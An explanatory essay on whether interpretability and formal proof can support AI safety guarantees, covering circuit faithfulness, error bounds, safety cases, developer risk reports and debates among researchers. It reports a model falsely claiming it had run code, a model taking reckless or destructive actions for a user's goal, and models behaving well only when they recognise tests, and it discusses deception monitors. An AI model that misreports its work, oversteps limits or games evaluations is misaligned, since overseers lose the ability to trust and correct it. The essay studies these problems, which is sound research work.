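Some researchers dispute that the small circuits describe what the models really do. A report from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing components at their averages is an imperfect test.

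Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. They suggest training a sparse model for use in safety cases, one that imitates an existing model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would make the circuits easier to study, but a guarantee about the original model would still need a proved bound on how much the two models can differ.

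### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

A network can contain many circuits that compute the same function, so the single circuit that a search normally returns may not be the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, contained 85 different circuits that each did so perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

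The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A match was perfect if changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

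Chen and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. By penalising overlap with a circuit they had already found, they obtained two IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 edges. After 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had just 11 edges in common.

For a proof, this does little harm. Suppose a verifier has shown that two circuits C and C′ both stay within δ of the network F on every input in the domain. Then for every such input x:

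|C(x) − C′(x)| ≤ |C(x) − F(x)| + |F(x) − C′(x)| ≤ 2δ.

A small difference between circuits does not justify using whichever one makes the safety property easier to prove if they have only passed sampled tests. The circuits may agree on every test prompt but disagree on other inputs, and the tests do not establish which one the model would follow there. Méloux and colleagues consider the practical argument that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. This is a good argument if someone has tested the prediction or control on the inputs that matter.

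Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to block a behaviour. Niels and Iván describe a simple case in which component B₁ does part of a task and suppresses a backup, B₂. The circuit containing B₁ but not B₂ is faithful, yet removing B₁ from the model does not stop the behaviour because B₂ takes over.

The results in GPT-2 are more mixed. When Chen and colleagues removed either of their two large circuits, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The other circuit could not do the task because the removal also took out the 96 edges they shared. So a second circuit won't necessarily work once the first is removed, especially since the search was designed to favour circuits whose removal would break the task.

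A smaller cut was much less effective. Chen and colleagues found a chain of three edges that was 86.7% accurate by itself. Cutting any one of these edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A developer who found this chain and cut one edge would have disabled the chain but not the behaviour, as in Somani's quotation experiment.

Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Replacing the neurons' values with those from a simpler question about the main character made the models favour Simba. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing four of the 12 was enough. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

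If the domain allows the copied values, each of these subsets is a contrastive reason. To guarantee the original answer, a developer would then have to control at least one neuron in each subset, and in any others outside the 12 that Yavuz selected.

### How errors in learned features enter a bound

Many researchers build circuits from learned features because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, approximates a list of activations h by a sum of a few features, ĥ, and is trained to minimise the average squared difference between them. Yin and colleagues give the remaining error as one reason their circuits capture the causes of the model's behaviour only approximately.

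To carry a proof about ĥ over to the real model, let r be the largest possible length of the error h − ĥ on any input in the domain. Let K be the most that an allowed token's lead over a forbidden one can change when h changes by one unit. If the proof over features guarantees a lead of m, then:

real lead ≥ m − K·r.

The guarantee carries over only if m is greater than K·r. For example, suppose h has length 100 and the squared error is 4% of the squared length of h. The error's length, r, is then 20, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. If K is 0.1, the lead over features, m, has to exceed 2. If the explanation replaces activations at 12 layers and each can reduce the lead by 2, the lead has to exceed 24.

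An average error measured on ordinary text cannot replace r in this bound, because the error may be much larger on unusual prompts, which an attacker is likely to try. A verifier would have to bound the error over the whole domain, so it would need to analyse the autoencoder and all the layers before it.

Features with a small error can also show the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies learned features that can each write to several later layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, these features could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same output. A proved bound on the output would still be valid, but a developer who wanted to block an intermediate step would not find it in the explanation.

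One way to avoid reconstruction error is to use neurons instead of autoencoder features. Claims about neurons concern the model's own values, so r is zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions using MLP neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoder features. However, Li and Subramani found that the important neurons vary greatly from prompt to prompt.

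### What a sample can support

Sampling can support a claim about how often a circuit and a model disagree on a known distribution of prompts. Li and Subramani, for example, measured the effect of removing each circuit on 200 prompts that they had not used to find it. If a circuit matched the model on all 200 held-out prompts, the 3/N rule would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of disagreement, with 95% confidence. For this bound to hold, the researchers would have to choose the circuit, the patching method and the definition of a match before seeing the results.

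This limit would not apply to prompts that someone else chooses. Even in Hadad and colleagues' image networks, most sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to the test images, and a language model's users can change the whole prompt.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with one of their own circuits. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and closes a Python list with two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. It did well on the task's usual examples. But the averaging suggested that extra open brackets in an earlier comment would cause a simple list to be treated as nested, and that a very long nested list would lower the average and be treated as simple. Both inputs caused these errors in the full model, and the long list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

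Developers could use circuits in the same way to search for prompts that disprove a safety claim, although a failed search would not prove the claim.

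## Proof and internal evidence in developers' safety assurances

A proof about a network's internals supports a safety assurance only as part of a larger argument, which engineers call a safety case. Its writers claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, present evidence such as tests, records and proofs, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. They usually divide a large claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence.

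### A hospital form

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' requests. Each patient fills in a form with 30 tick boxes and a field for age, from 0 to 119. Software turns the form into a prompt, and the model answers with one token, "urgent" or "routine". The hospital wants to claim that the tool never delays treatment for a heart attack.

The developer decides to prove that "urgent" is the top-scoring token on every form with the chest-pain box ticked. There are about 64 billion such forms (2²⁹ × 120), so running the model on all of them would take two years at 1,000 forms per second. Instead, the developer finds an activation condition and has a verifier prove that every such form meets it and that it guarantees "urgent". This would be far beyond any existing proof about a language model, but suppose it succeeds. The hospital's claim still depends on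 four other premises:

| Premise | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model labels every form with chest pain ticked "urgent" | the proof | the verifier has a bug |
| Every prompt comes from a form in the domain | checks on the software that builds prompts | an update adds a box for comments |
| The hospital runs the proved weights with the same arithmetic | comparison of files and settings | the supplier installs a new version |
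| Patients having a heart attack tick the chest-pain box | medical studies | some heart attacks cause no chest pain |
| Staff respond quickly to "urgent" | hospital records | too many requests get the label |

The last premise matters because a model that labelled every form "urgent" would also pass the proof. Staff would soon learn to ignore it.

How much the proof adds depends on the other premises. If the developer had instead tested 10,000 random chest-pain forms without a failure, the 3/N rule would give an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If 2% of patients having a heart attack don't tick the box, the proof lowers the upper bound on missed cases only from about 2.03% to 2%, which is hardly worth the effort. The proof would add much more if people could gain by choosing forms that fool the model.

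The premise about deployed weights can easily fail in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers that can switch a conversation to an older model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after blocks related to cybersecurity, and Opus 5 after blocks related to biology or AI research. These switches made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. A proof about Fable's weights would not cover the older models' answers.

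Safeguards can also be missing altogether. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lasted 11 months, until April 2026. Even a perfect proof about the filters would have been irrelevant to those chats.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases. *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, divides its argument about sabotage by Anthropic's models into numbered claims. The first concerns what to expect before testing, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The second is that tests before release found limited misalignment in particular contexts, but no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

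In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also defends a third claim, that the model could not have undermined those tests. The evidence includes the model's unreliability on complex tasks, measurements of its ability to recognise tests and to hide messages in ordinary text, and exercises with models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. It also includes interpretability work, labelled "exploratory". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also draws on monitoring during training and on assessments of how well the model can keep secrets or reason in ways people cannot read. All of this evidence is empirical rather than a formal proof about the model.

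Internal evidence has a similar role in the September system card. The evidence appears in a section on whether the alignment assessment is reliable, since a clever enough model might behave well only during tests. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which produces an English description of the activation at one token. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

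In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". This is fairly convincing, because the transcript independently confirms that the model had no tool for running code.

Another example is harder to check. In a long simulated conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on it, the model behaved well and kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody mentioned grading, but the descriptions called the conversation a "reward-model scoring example". The model did not consider in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test until much later, and then only briefly.

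All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the findings may not hold for the released weights. Monitoring had flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, which makes them a sensible place to look for problems but gives no estimate of how common those problems are in ordinary use. The descriptions may also be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the system can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor".

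To make such a description part of a proof, a developer would have to define the set of activations that count as "fabricated" and prove that the model's activations fall in that set whenever it makes up a result. Anthropic instead used the descriptions as leads for human reviewers, and concluded that none of the patterns were "indicators of significant misalignment concerns".

Anthropic had used internal evidence in a similar way in June. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive as it took them. This makes it less likely that the actions were innocent mistakes, but it does not set an upper bound on how often the model will act this way.

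Anthropic also steers models by adding or subtracting directions in their activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on some existing tests, but when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes later experiments of the same kind. Steering is good evidence that a test result depends on something inside the model. But steering can create states that no prompt produces, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

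In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence. The commentary *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model* describes the report's misalignment threat model as more formalised than its other two. A formal threat model sets out how harm could occur, which helps reviewers find gaps, but it does not prove that the harm won't occur.

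### Outside reviewers and the law

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these arguments with access to unpublished material. METR and a separate team inside Anthropic each reviewed a pilot risk report. According to Anthropic, both agreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk but questioned parts of the argument and evidence.

METR (2026) was more critical of the February report's section on automated AI research and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, but METR considered the survey weak evidence because of problems including its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

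METR's objection was to the inference from evidence to conclusion. A proof can show that a conclusion follows, and anyone can check it, but the claim must be stated precisely. Nobody has precisely stated the claim that "this model will not dangerously speed up AI research".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains more broadly that developers collect a lot of data and then decide by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. The complaint is about the November system card for the next models, which covers testing by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as Anthropic's own analysis of internals. Mowshowitz still tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for misalignment.

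The law does not currently encourage developers to produce formal proofs of safety. Anthropic's compliance framework covers rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act requires large developers to publish their approach to assessing catastrophic risks, and the EU code asks them to justify in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable. A developer can comply with both through tests and reasoned judgement, without a formal proof.

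### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Many people hope that internal evidence could one day support much stronger claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) can be found only by trial, whereas people who could look inside a model "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". A claim that every jailbreak is blocked would cover all inputs, so it would need something close to a proof. Amodei adds that companies avoid using AI in many high-stakes settings because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour.

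Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once shared the view that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but argues that people often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and models store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. Nanda writes that "rigorously proving the absence of deception circuits seems incredibly hard", because researchers may have missed one.

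Nanda instead proposes combining imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways. If a monitor of a model's written reasoning and a monitor of its activations each miss one in ten deceptive plans, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 100. If they miss the same plans, the second monitor catches nothing extra. Internal evidence is therefore most valuable when it and behavioural tests fail for different reasons.

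One reader of Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Nobody would have to prove that the circuit agrees with the network, because the circuit would be deployed instead, but the circuit itself would still need a safety proof. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address.

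Nanda has since held to this position. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he does not expect researchers to understand enough of a model to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his talk from December 2025, describes the DeepMind team's new approach of judging research by proxy tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. These tasks are measurable stand-ins for real safety problems.

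Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, which typically computes a weighted sum of them and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. The probe therefore tests a condition on activations, but without a proof. A system that stops when the alarm is raised works like the runtime check on a proved condition, except that harmful answers can get through.

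### Gao's case for complete circuits

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment yields a little information and the overall picture can mislead. Understanding the mechanism, in Gao's comparison, is like using a real debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

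Gao wants circuits that are "truly necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. Gao proposes testing for this with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

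As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits in weight-sparse models with the IOI circuit from 2022, which contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and does not explain the MLPs. The sparse models' circuits perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat harder test, because the activations outside them are fixed at averages over all the training text and not just over examples of the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the sparse models were built to be interpretable.

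Gao and colleagues next aim to build a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. They hope eventually to build one as capable as GPT-3. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

A commenter on Gao's post thinks that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because models contain components that take over when others fail and components that work against the rest. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the opposite approach, which judges interpretability only by whether it beats methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals. It argues that researchers who use this standard will keep the techniques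 that win those comparisons, not the ones that produce understanding.

A proved sufficient reason would not fully satisfy either side. It is less ambitious than Gao's goal, because a verifier can prove a property without anyone understanding the whole model. It is also a stricter standard than causal scrubbing, because even a perfect scrubbing score would cover only the tested texts. Nanda's argument about absence is strongest for deception, which nobody can yet specify. The argument is weaker for a property such as "this token never ranks first on these forms", because a proof over all the forms covers even the mechanisms that nobody has noticed.

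### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different route to guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can audit. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and it holds relative to the world model.

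This approach moves two of the hospital's premises into the proof. The specification would concern patients' health instead of a token, and the world model would have to include how often people with heart attacks report chest pain and how quickly staff respond. The result would be much closer to what the hospital wants to know, but the medical claims in the world model would still be uncertain assumptions.

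The framework also doesn't depend on explaining a network's internals. A verifier could check each action an AI system proposes, or a simpler program that the AI system has written to do the job. If that worked, sufficient reasons over hidden activations would be one of several possible tools, and often not the easiest to use.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a formal proof of safety applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. For many serious harms, nobody has an accurate enough model, and nobody could measure all the facts it would need. For example, whether a new molecule will poison people depends on details of human biology that nobody can currently simulate.

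This objection is very strong against a guarantee that an AI system will never cause serious harm of any kind. It is weaker for systems that act in a small environment that engineers can already model well. Engineers can also account for uncertainty by building the worst case within measured limits into the world model, but if those limits are wide, the verifier may have to reject nearly every useful action.

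### Why proof fits aviation better

Aviation software meets several of the conditions for formal proof that language models don't meet. Gopinath and colleagues note that engineers usually design safety-critical software from high-level requirements, often written formally, whereas neural networks learn from examples and often have no such requirements. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, expects developers to trace their code back to written requirements, and a supplement lets them replace some tests with formal proof.

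The collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu fits this tradition well. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each has a physical range, so engineers can define the whole domain in a few lines. The network chooses among five pieces of advice. One published requirement is, in essence, that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can translate every term in that requirement into limits on the inputs or a comparison of the outputs.

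Prophecy is a tool for finding activation conditions. Its creators, Gopinath and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere, list NASA, Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Department of Transportation among the organisations that have explored it. Exploring the tool falls far short of certifying an aircraft with it, but the interest makes sense because a proved condition on a network like ACAS Xu can support a requirement engineers have already written. Other parts of the safety case cover the sensors and the pilot's response.

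The advantage shrinks when a network's input comes from a camera. TaxiNet helps steer a taxiing aircraft from images, and its correct output is easy to specify because engineers can measure how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Its input domain is much harder to define, because no formula separates every possible view of a runway, in rain or at dusk or with worn paint, from images the camera would never take. A verifier can cover small changes to stored photographs, but engineers need test flights and other data to show that those photographs represent what the aircraft will encounter.

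A general-purpose language model has this problem with both its inputs and its outputs. The hospital tool avoids it by accepting only ticked boxes and an age, and returning one of two words. Developers could restrict inputs and outputs in the same way for other narrow jobs, such as deciding whether a payment request needs a person's approval, and write the requirement before training the model. Some of those jobs would then be simple enough for ordinary software, which is much easier to verify than a neural network.
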